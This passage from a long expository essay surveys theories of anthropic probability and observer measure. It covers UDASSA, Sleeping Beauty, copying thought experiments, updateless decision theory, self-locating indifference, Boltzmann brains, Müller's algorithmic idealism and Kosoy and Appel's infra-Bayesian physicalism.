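| Third, after the shooting | −2 | none | +2.1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

Nobody gains, and both copies lose. But a commenter replied that the probabilities should not return to 1/2. Someone who is still alive should rule out being the copy that died and rescale the rest, which gives 2/3 to not having been copied and 1/3 to being the survivor. At those odds the third trade loses about 0.63 bars on average, so the reasoner refuses it, and the trap works only against a halfer who fails to make this ordinary update.

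Another commenter on the post explained why the two sides get different numbers. If the shortest way to locate you is by coordinates, a duplicate is a second place to point to, and you should think it 2/3 likely that Omega copied you. If the shortest way is a search, such as "find the only human among the paperclips", then copying you makes the search return two results, and picking out either one takes another bit. The same distinction applies to Beauty. Locating her awakening by seconds since the big bang takes as many bits on Monday as on Tuesday, which favours 1/3, while "the awakening in this experiment" has one match after heads and two after tails, which favours 1/2.

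Rice raises a further difficulty. If Beauty's brain is in exactly the same state at all three awakenings, every locating program prints the same string. UDASSA assigns that string a single measure, which doesn't by itself give a probability for heads. Getting one requires the further assumption that the probability of heads equals the share of the string's measure that comes from worlds where the coin landed heads.

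### The Born probabilities

Quantum mechanics assigns each possible outcome of a measurement a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of seeing an outcome is the square of the amplitude's size. If every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, as in Everett's interpretation, it is unclear why observers should expect these particular probabilities.

In his first post, Christiano uses the Born rule as a test. If the measure of observer-moments does not agree with the rule, even with some additional physics, he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse. He hoped to prove that, once a program has described the whole quantum state, the number of ways to specify an observer-moment depends on its squared amplitude. He thought this would be a geometrical fact, easy to verify or refute, for any particular way of picking out observer-moments. A proof would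 have derived the Born rule if he could also rule out other short ways of specifying an observer-moment. He promised to report on the calculation.

His second post makes a weaker argument. It compares two locating programs that compute the quantum state at a given time and then use random bits to select one configuration of the world. Program A selects configurations in proportion to their squared amplitudes, and program B selects them in proportion to the amplitudes themselves.

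If a measurement has two outcomes with squared amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.2, their amplitudes are in the ratio 2 to 1, so program B gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In real laboratories, a hundred such measurements typically yield the first outcome about 80 times. To select a particular record with 80 first outcomes, program A needs about 72 bits and program B about 78.5. The 6.3-bit difference gives A about 79 times the weight of B. After 10,000 measurements the difference is 630 bits, which exceeds any plausible difference between the lengths of the two programs.

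This shows that UDASSA is compatible with the Born probabilities but does not derive them. Program A gives the shorter description because the records already follow the Born rule, just as any correct law describes the data more briefly than an incorrect one. Program B also picks out observers, whose records would make B look right, and the argument does not show that A's observers have more measure than B's. A commenter complained that Christiano had shown only that the rule fits the observations, whereas an explanation would derive it from something simpler. Christiano replied that he aimed to show why Ockham's razor may account for the Born rule in the same way as for the rest of physics.

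Another commenter suggested that A is the simpler program. The sum of the squared amplitudes stays constant as a quantum state evolves, so A has to scale them to add up to 1 only once, while B would have to rescale at every moment. That gives A some advantage before considering the data. But a single instruction can make B rescale whenever necessary, and the universal prior depends on the instruction's length, regardless of how often it runs. One commenter on *Down with Solomonoff Induction* says Solomonoff's method solves the Born rule "for free", which is more than Christiano showed.

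### Measure as existence and measure as concern

A high measure could mean that an observer-moment exists to a greater degree or that someone cares about it more. Dai described both readings in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, alongside the more familiar views that probabilities are beliefs about which possible world is real or about which of many real worlds you are in. On the existence reading, some worlds contain more "reality fluid" than others. On the concern reading, all possible worlds are real, and a world's probability is how much you care about what happens there.

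Dai thought that every interpretation of the universal prior involved an arbitrary choice. A prior should represent total ignorance, but a universal prior already contains information about the choice of reference machine. He leaned towards treating the prior as a measure of how much someone cares about each world, because people's values can be arbitrary, whereas an arbitrary fact about how real each world is would need an explanation.

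In the discussion of Christiano's second post, Dai said he was still undecided between the readings. He reserved the name UDASSA for the existence reading and suggested "universal measure of care" for the other. The choice affects what one can do about implausible results. If measure is existence, simulations on a computer two atoms thick may be more real than those on a thinner one, whether we like it or not. If measure is concern, people can decide that they don't care about the thickness of a computer. In a milder example from Rice, walking around changes your distance from the locating program's reference point and so may change your measure, yet you never feel more or less real.

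Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician whom *PSA* (2026) lists among the supporters of a "caring measure", goes further and denies that existence comes in degrees. He presents his case as an imaginary conversation about creatures that evolve in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. One speaker wants the creatures to flourish even if nobody ever runs the simulation. When he learns that their rules take millions of bits to describe, he still wants this, but much less, because he finds complex life more beautiful when it arises from simple beginnings. He sees no need to believe that simple worlds exist more, because he already weights worlds by simplicity when he acts and the belief would not change his decisions.

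Garrabrant also responded to the objection that his weighting is unfair to people in complicated universes. He imagines each universe written in some language on an endless tape, and gives every tape equal weight. A universe with a short description gets more total weight because it appears on more tapes, just as short programs can be padded in more ways in Hutter's proof.

Replying to Garrabrant in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benya (2014) objected that under the universal prior, a world that takes twenty extra bits to describe would have to matter about a million times less. In the discussion, Dai questioned why anyone's concern should follow the universal prior. If weights are values, some other distribution seems just as plausible, and the universal prior might be a distraction.

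*PSA* calls the concern reading "a bit unmotivated", since probabilities should not depend entirely on preferences. A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if nothing but concern sets the weights, you shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes your way. Another participant asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if given a watertight argument that all worlds are real. If not, he already cares more about simple worlds. That reply makes the concern reading consistent with ordinary behaviour, but doesn't preserve UDASSA's apparent explanation of why you find yourself in a lawful world, which is that, on the existence reading, such worlds contain most of the measure. On the concern reading, no fact makes lawful worlds more likely, and Garrabrant regards the question of why you are in one as misconceived.

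### Copying twice

Christiano wanted a measure for making decisions. He believed that the brain has built-in preferences between probability distributions over experiences, and UDASSA would supply the distribution. Dai objected that this is the wrong kind of distribution. People's intuitive preferences concern what will happen to them next, such as a 50% chance of remaining the original and a 50% chance of becoming the copy. UDASSA gives each observer-moment an absolute weight and does not specify which later moments continue which earlier ones.

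Suppose someone copies you at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1, so that there are three people at time 2. If you follow your path through these events, you have an even chance of remaining the original at time 0, and nothing happens to the original afterwards, so your probability of being the original is 1/2. If you consider only the three people at time 2, the probability is 1/3. UDASSA can assign a measure to each of the three observer-moments, but it does not determine which probability you should use.

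Rice suggests that a locating program could find one observer-moment in the usual way and then follow the consciousness through time, which should take fewer bits than finding each moment separately. Such a program would need one bit at each copying to specify which body to follow. It would need one bit to reach the original and two bits to reach each of the other two people, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Separate addresses of equal length give 1/3 each. These numbers are still measures of observer-moments at time 2, and reading them as your chances of becoming one person or another takes an additional assumption about personal identity.

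Finney acknowledged the problem when he asked whether you are first one pattern and then another. He still held that if you face a low-measure future and a high-measure one, you should expect to experience the high-measure one. Dai thought that a consistent follower of UDASSA would have to give up the idea of remaining oneself or becoming a copy, and instead choose between distributions over unconnected moments.

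### Dai's move to updateless decision theory

Dai had already concluded that decisions don't need such a distribution. His 2007 argument, reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, uses another case of copying. A mad scientist has uploaded your brain into a computer from which you cannot escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 copies of you. He then asks you whether it landed on 0, and will support your family if the answer is right. The copies all run identically, so they give the same answer.

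If every copy counts equally, 91 of the 100 people who might be answering are in the world where the die shows 0, so you should be 91% confident of a 0. Dai would still answer "no", because he cares about supporting his family. The number of copies doesn't affect that outcome, and "no" achieves it in nine times as many worlds.

A commenter questioned the 91%, since specifying a particular copy takes additional bits, like the halfer's extra bit, and these could bring the figure back to 10%. Another commenter accepted the 91% but noted that the family gets the money once per world, however many copies answer, so you can be 91% confident of a 0 and still be right to bet against it. Dai's case therefore shows only that one can choose well without the probability, not that the probability is wrong.

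Dai (2007) concluded more broadly, in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, that if a decision does not depend on which observer you are likely to be, there is no need to draw observers at random or to have an objective measure to draw them from. The decision depends instead on the measure of the outcomes it affects, which can simply express how much you care about them. Dai later developed this approach into updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses its response to each possible experience by comparing the results across all the worlds where something makes the same choice. It does not revise the weights of worlds when it learns what it is experiencing.

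For Sleeping Beauty, this replaces the question of how confident she should be with the question of how she should bet. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (David Matolcsi, 2026) works through several bets. If she bets at every awakening, gaining $2 if the coin landed heads and losing $1 each time if it landed tails, she breaks even on average, as a thirder would expect. If the prize is a piece of chocolate, the answer depends on whether she thinks eating it twice and forgetting is better than eating it once. She should bet as if the probability of heads were 1/3 if she thinks it is twice as good, and about 0.38 if she sees no difference.

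Updateless decision theory still needs weights for worlds, and Dai's doubts about how to choose them remain. But the weights apply to whole histories, so they no longer depend on the length of the program that locates an observer. If that length matters at all, it must matter through the agent's values, as a reason to care more about people whom a shorter program can locate.

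## Counting identical observers equally, or starting from their states

UDASSA can give different weights to two people in one world who have the same memories and thoughts. Equal counting gives them the same weight, however long a description it takes to locate each one. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo defend this rule for cosmology in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026). A theory of a very large universe may predict many exact copies of an experimenter, with no way for her to tell which copy she is.

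### The Principle of Self-Locating Indifference

Azhar and colleagues describe an observer by her subjective state, which is everything she believes at one instant about herself and her surroundings, whether true or false. They treat a cosmological theory as a list of possible universes with a probability for each. Their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference tells you to predict your future as if your present instant were a random draw, with equal chances, from all the instants in the same subjective state across a very long list of universes generated by the theory. The probability that you live in universe U is then

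$$P(U \mid S) = \frac{P(U)\,n(U)}{\sum_{V} P(V)\,n(V)}$$

where S is your subjective state, P(U) is the probability that the theory gives to U, and n(U) is the number of instants in U that share your state.

Suppose a theory allows two universes, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The first contains one observer in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second contains two, one of whom will have a heart attack within a day. A list of 3,000 universes would include about 1,000 of the first kind and 2,000 of the second. Together they would contain about 5,000 observers in your state, and about 3,000 of them would have a heart attack, so your probability of having one is 60%.

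The principle compares only observers in the same subjective state, so it avoids both Bostrom's problem of choosing a reference class and an objection by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. They imagined a theory in which intelligent beings on Jupiter far outnumber those on Earth, and thought it absurd to reject the theory merely because it would make humans atypical. Azhar and colleagues agree, since a human and a being on Jupiter would not share a subjective state.

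They change the story so that the principle does apply. Theory A implies that 100 billion people carry a hidden gene and 100 million do not, while theory B implies that only the 100 million non-carriers exist. You fall ill and take a drug that cures carriers and harms everyone else, and it harms you. The probability of this outcome is 1/1,001 under theory A and 1 under theory B, so the result favours B by 1,001 to 1.

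### The argument from counting winners

The main argument for the principle is that more people will be right if everyone uses it. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin imagined a conference where 80% of the guests wear white hats and 20% wear black ones. Nobody can see her own hat, and each guest must bet £100 on its colour. If everyone bets on white, 80% win, compared with half if everyone bets at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white have made money.

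Hartle and Srednicki called this kind of reasoning a "selection fallacy", because no physical process picked you at random from the group. Azhar and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which scientists make five clones of a sleeping person and destroy the original. Each clone has two numbers from 1 to 5, one for its order of creation and one assigned by a fair random draw. The clones bet on each number, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. If the scientists repeat the procedure on every clone for 100 rounds, 99.77% of the clones end up making money on their creation numbers, and the same percentage make money on their random numbers. Even if the clones pooled their records, they could not tell which numbers came from the random draw.

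This answers the charge of a fallacy well, but it is a weaker answer to UDASSA because it assumes that observers count equally, which is false under UDASSA. Azhar and colleagues judge a rule by the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions, which counts each observer once. Someone who gives observers unequal measure would want the correct observers to hold as much of the measure as possible, and could accept that most observers are wrong.

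Srednicki and Hartle allow a physicist to combine a theory with any set of probabilities for being one copy rather than another. Azhar and colleagues also object that this would protect almost any theory from refutation. In a large enough universe, someone will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 5 degrees, and a physicist could make 5 degrees the prediction by assuming that we are that person. Weights based on the description length needed to locate each copy leave much less room for this, because once someone has chosen a reference machine, the weights are fixed before the data arrive.

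### Room 1 and room 10

Critics of UDASSA have objected to the weights themselves. Suppose God makes a million identical people in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and the shortest program for locating each person contains the room number in binary. The reference machine reads three symbols (0, 1 and an end marker), so each added symbol divides a program's weight by three. The last column of the table gives each person's share of the total weight if the row of rooms never ends. The shares with a million rooms are almost the same as those in the table.

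| Room | In binary | Digits | Share of the weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/9 |
| 10 | 1010 | 4 | 1/81 |
| 100 | 1100100 | 7 | 1/2,187 |

The person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the identical person in room 10 and over a billion times the weight of the person in room 1,000,000.

Now suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other awakening. The weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, so you should be 75% confident of being in room 1. Someone offers you $30 if you are in room 1, on condition that you pay $70 if you are in room 2. Your expected gain is

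$$0.75 \times \$30 - 0.25 \times \$70 = \$22.50 - \$17.50 = \$5$$

so you accept. But the same reasoning leads you to accept at both awakenings, and together they lose $40 every time. At even odds you would have expected to lose $20, and would have refused. If the rooms had the numbers 0 and 1, whose binary forms are equally long, UDASSA would give even odds too.

A follower of UDASSA can answer that the $40 is a loss only if a dollar counts equally in both rooms. On the existence reading of measure, the winning awakening, in room 1, contains three quarters of the reality. But the two awakenings differ only in the number on the door, and it is hard to see what room 1 could have three times as much of. The concern reading avoids this difficulty, but you would then care 729 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the person in room 100, only because 1 has fewer binary digits than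 100.

Dai's updateless approach avoids the loss, because someone who chooses one policy for both awakenings adds up the money and refuses the bet. The bet is therefore an argument against using measure as betting odds, but it does not show that measure has no other use.

Nobody expects the shortest real address to be a door number. If you don't know which of ten people has the shortest address, you can divide your belief evenly among them, and you will then bet exactly as someone who counts them equally does. The critics reply that some people would still have more weight than others, even if nobody knew who they were. The differences in weight would probably be large.

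### Infinitely many copies

Equal counting fails when there are infinitely many copies. If each copy has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero.

Proportions do not help unless the copies come in some order. If infinitely many guests wear white hats and infinitely many wear black ones, the proportion of white hats depends on how the guests line up. It is half if the colors alternate, and two thirds if two white hats come before each black one. Cosmologists call their version of this difficulty the measure problem, and their choice of rule for cutting off the count can change which kind of observer is more common. Azhar and colleagues set the problem aside and consider only universes of finite size. They expect their principle to extend to infinite universes once someone solves it.

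Unlike equal weights, the weights in the table add up to 1 over an endless row of rooms. This works because the room numbers put the people in an order, and a different numbering would give more weight to different people. But probabilities for infinitely many people can't all be equal, so anyone who wants ordinary probabilities in an infinite universe has to give some copies more weight than others.

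### How far a large population can raise a theory's probability

Equal counting combined with the self-indication assumption also favours theories that imply more observers, with no limit on how strongly. The presumptuous philosopher's odds of a trillion to one would rise by another factor of a trillion if his theory implied a trillion times more observers.

Locating cost puts a limit on this. Take two theories whose world programs are equally long. The first contains one person in your state, with a locating cost of s bits. The second contains n such people, with costs s₁ to sₙ. Counting one program for each person, the odds in favour of the second theory are

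$$\frac{2^{-s_1} + 2^{-s_2} + \dots + 2^{-s_n}}{2^{-s}} \le 2^{s}$$

By Kraft's inequality, the top of the fraction cannot exceed 1. The odds therefore cannot exceed 2^s to 1, however large n is.

In the rooms example, a person alone in room 1 has a third of the weight of an endless row of people. A theory with infinitely many people is thus at most three times as likely as an equally simple theory with one. If the smaller theory has a million people instead of one, adding infinitely many more raises the weight by only about 0.03%.

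The limit can be much higher than this. Hutter's address for one person on Earth takes 111 bits, which would allow odds of about 10^33 to 1. A trillion, about 2^40, is far below that limit. If a trillion copies all had addresses of about 111 bits, as they might if the addresses were coordinates, a follower of UDASSA would favour the populous theory by nearly a trillion to one, just as the philosopher does. Weights that fall steeply keep the limit low but treat identical people very differently. Making them fall more slowly is fairer to the people in the later rooms but allows the philosopher most of his conclusion.

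### Charging for the population instead

One could try to counter the philosopher's preference for larger populations by penalizing a theory for its population size while still counting every observer equally. A world program that creates n observers may have to contain the number n, which takes K(n) bits. This divides the theory's weight by 2^K(n), while equal counting multiplies it by n. Whether the penalty is large enough to offset the factor of n depends on n.

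For a number near a trillion with no pattern in its digits, the standard prefix-free code takes about 51.5 bits. On net, this makes the populous theory about 3,000 times less likely than a theory with one observer and no number to specify. But round numbers have short descriptions. If a program can express 10^12 in 20 bits, the populous theory is almost a million times more likely. A program for ten to the power of ten billion need not be much longer, so the advantage still has no upper limit.

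In most cosmological theories, the number of observers, n, follows from the laws and the initial state. K(n) is therefore at most a little more than the length of the theory, which the prior already penalises. In the philosopher's case, the two theories are equally simple by assumption, and a further penalty would count the same bits twice. So the K(n) bits penalise an arbitrary number written into a theory, but only the length of an observer's address limits the advantage of a large population.

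### Weighting universes but not theories

Azhar and colleagues call the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion a "patent absurdity" and try to avoid it in another way. They weight the possible universes within a theory by population, but do not give a theory a higher prior probability for having many observers.

They justify the weighting within a theory with an example of two equally probable universes, one containing a million observers in your state and the other containing one. If the observers in each universe are numbered and an outsider tells you that your number is 1, you should consider the two universes equally likely, because each has exactly one observer with that number. But if you live in the first universe, you were equally likely to have any number up to a million. So before you learn your number, the first universe must be a million times more likely than the second. They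 note that the same reasoning gives the answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which most physicists they know accept.

The difficulty is deciding where one theory ends and another begins. Suppose physicists are unsure which of two laws holds, and one law implies a million observers in your state while the other implies one. If the laws are two theories with equal prior probabilities, the number of observers does not affect their relative probability. If they are two possible outcomes of a single theory in which a chance event chose the law, the first outcome is a million times more likely. The universal prior treats both cases the same, because a bit that selects one of two laws halves the weight whether we call it part of the program or a coin toss.

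### Boltzmann brains and equal counting

In the standard cosmological model, if empty space is perfectly stable, the universe expands forever and becomes almost empty. Its temperature never reaches zero, so random fluctuations very occasionally produce a brain with false memories. Given unlimited time, these Boltzmann brains outnumber the observers who evolved on planets, even among observers in your exact subjective state. If all observers in that state count equally, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

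A Boltzmann brain would see its surroundings dissolve almost at once, but you cannot rule out being one by remembering that yours have lasted. A Boltzmann brain could have the same memory by accident.

Azhar and colleagues admit that no sound argument rules out a theory dominated by Boltzmann brains, but they reject such theories as useless. If only a tiny fraction q of the observers like you are ordinary, the probability that the theory is true and you are ordinary is the theory's prior probability multiplied by q, which is negligible. So if the theory is true, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and cannot do science. This is a reason not to work on the theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is false.

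### Müller's postulate

To count observers equally, you start with a list of universes and then consider where in them you might be. The physicist Markus Müller instead starts with your present state, without assuming any universe. In *Algorithmic idealism* he argues that an agent should be able to learn from physics what to expect next, and that a description of the world sometimes cannot provide this.

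Müller gives the example of a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run it as a simulation after his death. The patient wants to know whether he will wake up in the computer. His doctor replies that this is not a real question, since they both know that a body will die and a program will run. No outsider can settle it by experiment, because the simulated person will say he has just woken up whether the patient's experience continued or a new person began with his memories. Müller calls such cases private experiments, because only the person who undergoes them can observe the result.

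In the simplest version of his theory, your state is a finite string of bits x, which grows as you learn more. The postulate is that x will be followed by the bits y with probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(xy)}{P(x)}$$

where P is a normalised form of the universal prior and xy is the string x with y added at the end. Solomonoff used this formula to predict data from a source he did not know. Müller's slides on *Algorithmic idealism*, from August 2026, present the same number as a basic chance in nature. It does not express ignorance about where you are, because there is nowhere for you to be. You are, in his phrase, an "unembedded pattern".

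The postulate supplies the probabilities that Dai found missing from UDASSA, from each state to the next.

### How an external world emerges

A theory that doesn't assume a physical world still has to agree with physics where physics works. Müller assumes that the probabilities given by physical laws are in principle computable. A theorem of Solomonoff's then implies that if physical laws generate your states, P(y | x) almost certainly converges to the physical probability as x grows. Someone with a long enough record of a lawful world should therefore expect its laws to continue.

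This does not explain why anyone should acquire such a record, which Müller addresses with a second theorem. He defines a candidate world as a random process W that a computer could simulate, together with a computable function f that reads the observer's state from it. He proves that, for an observer starting from the empty string, the probabilities of the observer's next states will converge on those given by W with a probability of at least 2^−K(W). An external world then emerges in the sense that the observer will see what they would have seen if W had existed and f had located them in it.

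The function f plays the same role as a locating program. Under the postulate, location adds nothing to the description length, but describing the observer's experience as experience of a world still requires specifying both W and f.

The theorem guarantees only a tiny minimum probability for each world, 2^−160,000 for a world of 160,000 bits. It is useful for comparing worlds, since simpler worlds have larger minimums. Müller accepts that his theory can't predict most properties of the world we see.

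### Duplicates, simulations and Boltzmann brains in Müller's theory

Duplication is a private experiment too. Müller's slides on *Algorithmic idealism* include an example from his work with Caroline Jones. Freya goes to sleep, and someone makes two copies of her. One wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Even a complete physical description, which includes both copies, does not give Freya a probability of seeing blue.

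Müller's theory does in principle give a probability, P(y | x), where x is Freya's state before the copying and y is the experience of a blue room. The formula depends only on these two states, so the number of copies does not enter it directly. If someone made 99 green-room copies and one blue-room copy, a person who counts the copies equally would expect green with 99% confidence. Müller's postulate does not imply 99%, and nobody can calculate the actual figure from the formula, because the universal prior is uncomputable. The copies share a single state until they see their rooms, and the theory does not distinguish between them before then.

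In another part of the same experiment, someone erases the copies' memories and merges them back into one Freya. The simple version of the theory only ever adds bits to a state, so it can't represent this or the drug in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Müller calls this version incomplete and lists a replacement, the "Parfit graph model", as due in 2026 or 2027.

The theory also implies that switching off a simulation does not generally end the lives of the people in it. Their last state still has possible successors, and P assigns probabilities to those successors whether or not any computer is running. Someone who counts identical observers equally would instead need to know how many other copies of that state exist, and would have no observers left to count if there were none.

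Müller says that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. The postulate suggests that this is because your present state contains a long record of orderly experience, and short programs that produce such a record mostly continue it. A program that produced the same record and then switched to chaos would usually need extra bits to specify when to switch. The calculation starts from your present state rather than from a universe, so it does not include the number of Boltzmann brains.

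In 2008 the physicist Don Page suggested that empty space might have to decay within billions of years, since otherwise Boltzmann brains would come to outnumber ordinary observers. If Müller is right, a large number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to expect such a decay or to reject a cosmological theory that predicts them.

No public experiment can test these verdicts against equal counting, because Müller's theory is meant to agree with ordinary physics wherever other people can check the results. Its distinctive predictions concern what only one person could observe. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), a commentary on the theory, states in a revised version that the original described the theory too strongly. The revision presents the theory as an active research programme that has not settled these problems.

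## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: asking which computations the world runs

Müller starts from the observer's state and uses no model of the world. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that does model the world but needs no address to locate the observer in it. An agent that follows the theory knows its own program. It takes a description of the world from no particular viewpoint and works out whether such a world would run that program, and on what inputs. If the world would run the program on the input "red room", the agent should expect to see a red room.

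Kosoy and Appel want to avoid bridge rules because they suspect that a bridge rule takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Hutter's figure for the observer's address left out the bridge rule, and neither he nor Kosoy and Appel have measured the length of one.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra bits can be a much bigger problem for an agent that acts as well as predicts than for one that only predicts. When predicting, Solomonoff's method needs only about a thousand mistakes to make up for a thousand extra bits. But an agent that has to find a password of n binary digits by trial and error may need about 2^n attempts.

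Bridge rules also give some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. Kosoy gives an example in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, after which a constant of nature changes. "All pixels black" is a very short description in terms of the AI's input, so this hypothesis is only a few bits longer than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss it, because a towel on a camera is a complicated arrangement of particles with no special place in the laws of physics.

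### Sets of probability distributions

A Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to each event. Kosoy and Appel's earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism, instead gives the agent a set of probability distributions. The set is convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. Someone offers a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The expected gain could be anything from −$0.20 to $0.40, so the agent values the bet at −$0.20 and declines it. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when an agent has no single probability to work with.

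Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered with the example of an agent that sees one new bit a day. The even-numbered bits follow a law, but the agent knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If two thirds of them turn out to be 0, none of its hypotheses fits the whole sequence, and it may fail to learn the law that the even bits follow. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include the law and leave the odd bits unspecified. Any agent that is part of the world needs such incomplete hypotheses, since it can't contain a full model of something larger than itself.

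The agent must also be uncertain about mathematics. Kosoy and Appel test whether the world runs a program by asking whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. To apply this test, the agent needs a hypothesis that allows more than one output.

### A joint belief about outputs and physical states

A hypothesis in this theory covers two sets of possibilities and the connection between them. The first, Φ, contains the possible states of the physical world, where a state can be a whole history. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one can describe the world in atoms and another in quantum fields.

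Each member y of the second set, Γ, is a list that gives every program a possible output. Most of these lists contain errors, such as 7 × 9 = 42 instead of 63. The lists even give outputs for programs that never halt, which does no harm because no observation could contradict those entries.

The hypothesis Θ is a convex set of weightings over pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state. The weights are like probabilities but may add up to less than 1, and if Θ contains a weighting, it also contains every smaller one. Because the weights apply to pairs, they can connect mathematics to physics. For example, before you run a program, you may not know its output or what number will appear on the screen, but you expect the two to match.

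### The bridge transform

The bridge transform uses Θ to determine which programs the world runs. It adds a third item to each pair, a set α of the output lists that the physical facts leave open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025), which revises the theory, explains α with the product 7 × 9. If α contains lists with different answers, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer. Nobody has worked it out, typed it into a calculator, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If every list in α has the answer 63, the result is manifest, and the world runs the computation.

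Formally, the bridge transform of Θ is the set of all weightings θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

$$\text{1. } \theta(y,\alpha,x) > 0 \text{ only if } y \in \alpha$$

$$\text{2. } \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\big(\chi_{y\in\alpha}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\theta\big)\in\Theta \quad\text{for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The first condition requires the true list of outputs to be among those left open. The second must hold for every rule s that replaces lists with other lists. We apply s to y, leave α and x unchanged, and use χ to discard the cases in which the new list isn't in α. We then use pr to drop α, and the resulting weighting must be in Θ. This means that the hypothesis must still allow the result when we change the outputs in any way that the physical facts leave open.

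Kosoy and Appel did not arrive at the definition through this interpretation. They defend it mainly by its mathematical properties.

### One program and one physical bit

The smallest example has one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one physical bit. The agent has no information about the output. Under one hypothesis, the physical bit copies the output, and under another, it is a fair coin toss regardless of the output.

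If the output is 0, then α is either {0, 1}, which leaves the output undetermined, or {0}, which fixes it at 0. We can test each possibility by changing the output to 1.

| Hypothesis | α | Effect of changing the output to 1 | Meets condition 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit copies output | {0, 1} | Output 1 with bit 0, which the hypothesis forbids | No |
| Bit copies output | {0} | Discarded, since 1 is not in α | Yes |
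| Bit is a coin toss | {0, 1} | Output 1 with a fair bit, which the hypothesis allows | Yes |
| Bit is a coin toss | {0} | Discarded, since 1 is not in α | Yes |

If the bit copies the output, α can only be {0}, so the output is manifest and the world runs the program. If the bit is a coin toss, α can be {0, 1}, so the output need not be manifest. But α can also be {0}, so the agent can't rule out that the world runs the program somewhere. The agent can't rule this out for any program under any hypothesis.

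The answer can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the bit matches the output 90% of the time. The bit is then 0 with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.1 if the output is 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap is the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running, so here the world runs it with probability at least 80%.

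### What goes wrong with a single distribution

Kosoy says that the bridge transform degenerates under ordinary probability, where more or less every program counts as running. In the coin-toss case, this happens if each output has a probability of exactly 1/2. In any weighting that adds up to 1, none of the probability of output 0 can then go with α = {0, 1}, because changing 0 to 1 would raise the probability of output 1 above 1/2, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. The same holds with the outputs swapped, so α must be {0} when the output is 0 and {1} when it is 1. The program therefore counts as running even though the physical bit has nothing to do with it. In the earlier version, the change was allowed because the agent's set contained every possible probability for output 1.

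An agent that is certain of an output is in the same position. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, where the answer would always be yes.

Whatever a hypothesis takes as certain automatically counts as manifest, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to describe the world from no particular viewpoint. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves and suggest that once an agent has learned a hypothesis, its memory is a physical record of the facts in that hypothesis, so those facts really are manifest. This doesn't cover hypotheses that an agent is only considering, and they leave that question open.

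### Finding the agent without an address

An agent's program takes the history of its observations and actions as input and returns its next action. Kosoy described to Filan how an agent would use this program to check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers two cases, one in which its program responds to the input "red room" by returning "raise the left hand" and one in which it returns "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases under the hypothesis, the world runs the program on that input, and the agent can expect to see the room. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify the agent's position or how light becomes an image in its camera.

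The agent chooses among policies, which are complete plans for responding to every possible history. For each policy, it keeps the part of the hypothesis in which its program follows that policy and calculates the worst expected loss, then picks the policy with the smallest such loss. Like Dai's updateless agent, it chooses before taking its observations into account. Unlike Dai's, it takes responsibility for an action only if the memories behind it are real, meaning that the world also runs the program on every earlier stage of the same history. Without this restriction, the agent would have to allow for simulations that start it with false memories, and it could never trust its experience enough to learn.

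Description length still matters because the agent needs a prior over hypotheses, and Kosoy wants it to favour simple ones. The description of a hypothesis now covers the physical states and how they depend on the outputs of programs. A law that changes when the agent's camera goes black no longer has a short description, because it has to specify that event in physical terms. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would take about as many extra bits as the agent's source code.

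Kosoy and Appel did not define the prior. Kosoy suggested to Filan building it like Solomonoff's, but from machines that can consult an oracle, an outside source of answers. Knightian uncertainty about the oracle's answers would then give each machine a set of distributions. Kosoy and Appel also do not estimate how many bits it takes to describe the dependence of physics on programs, so we don't know how much shorter their hypotheses would be than a world program and a locating program together.

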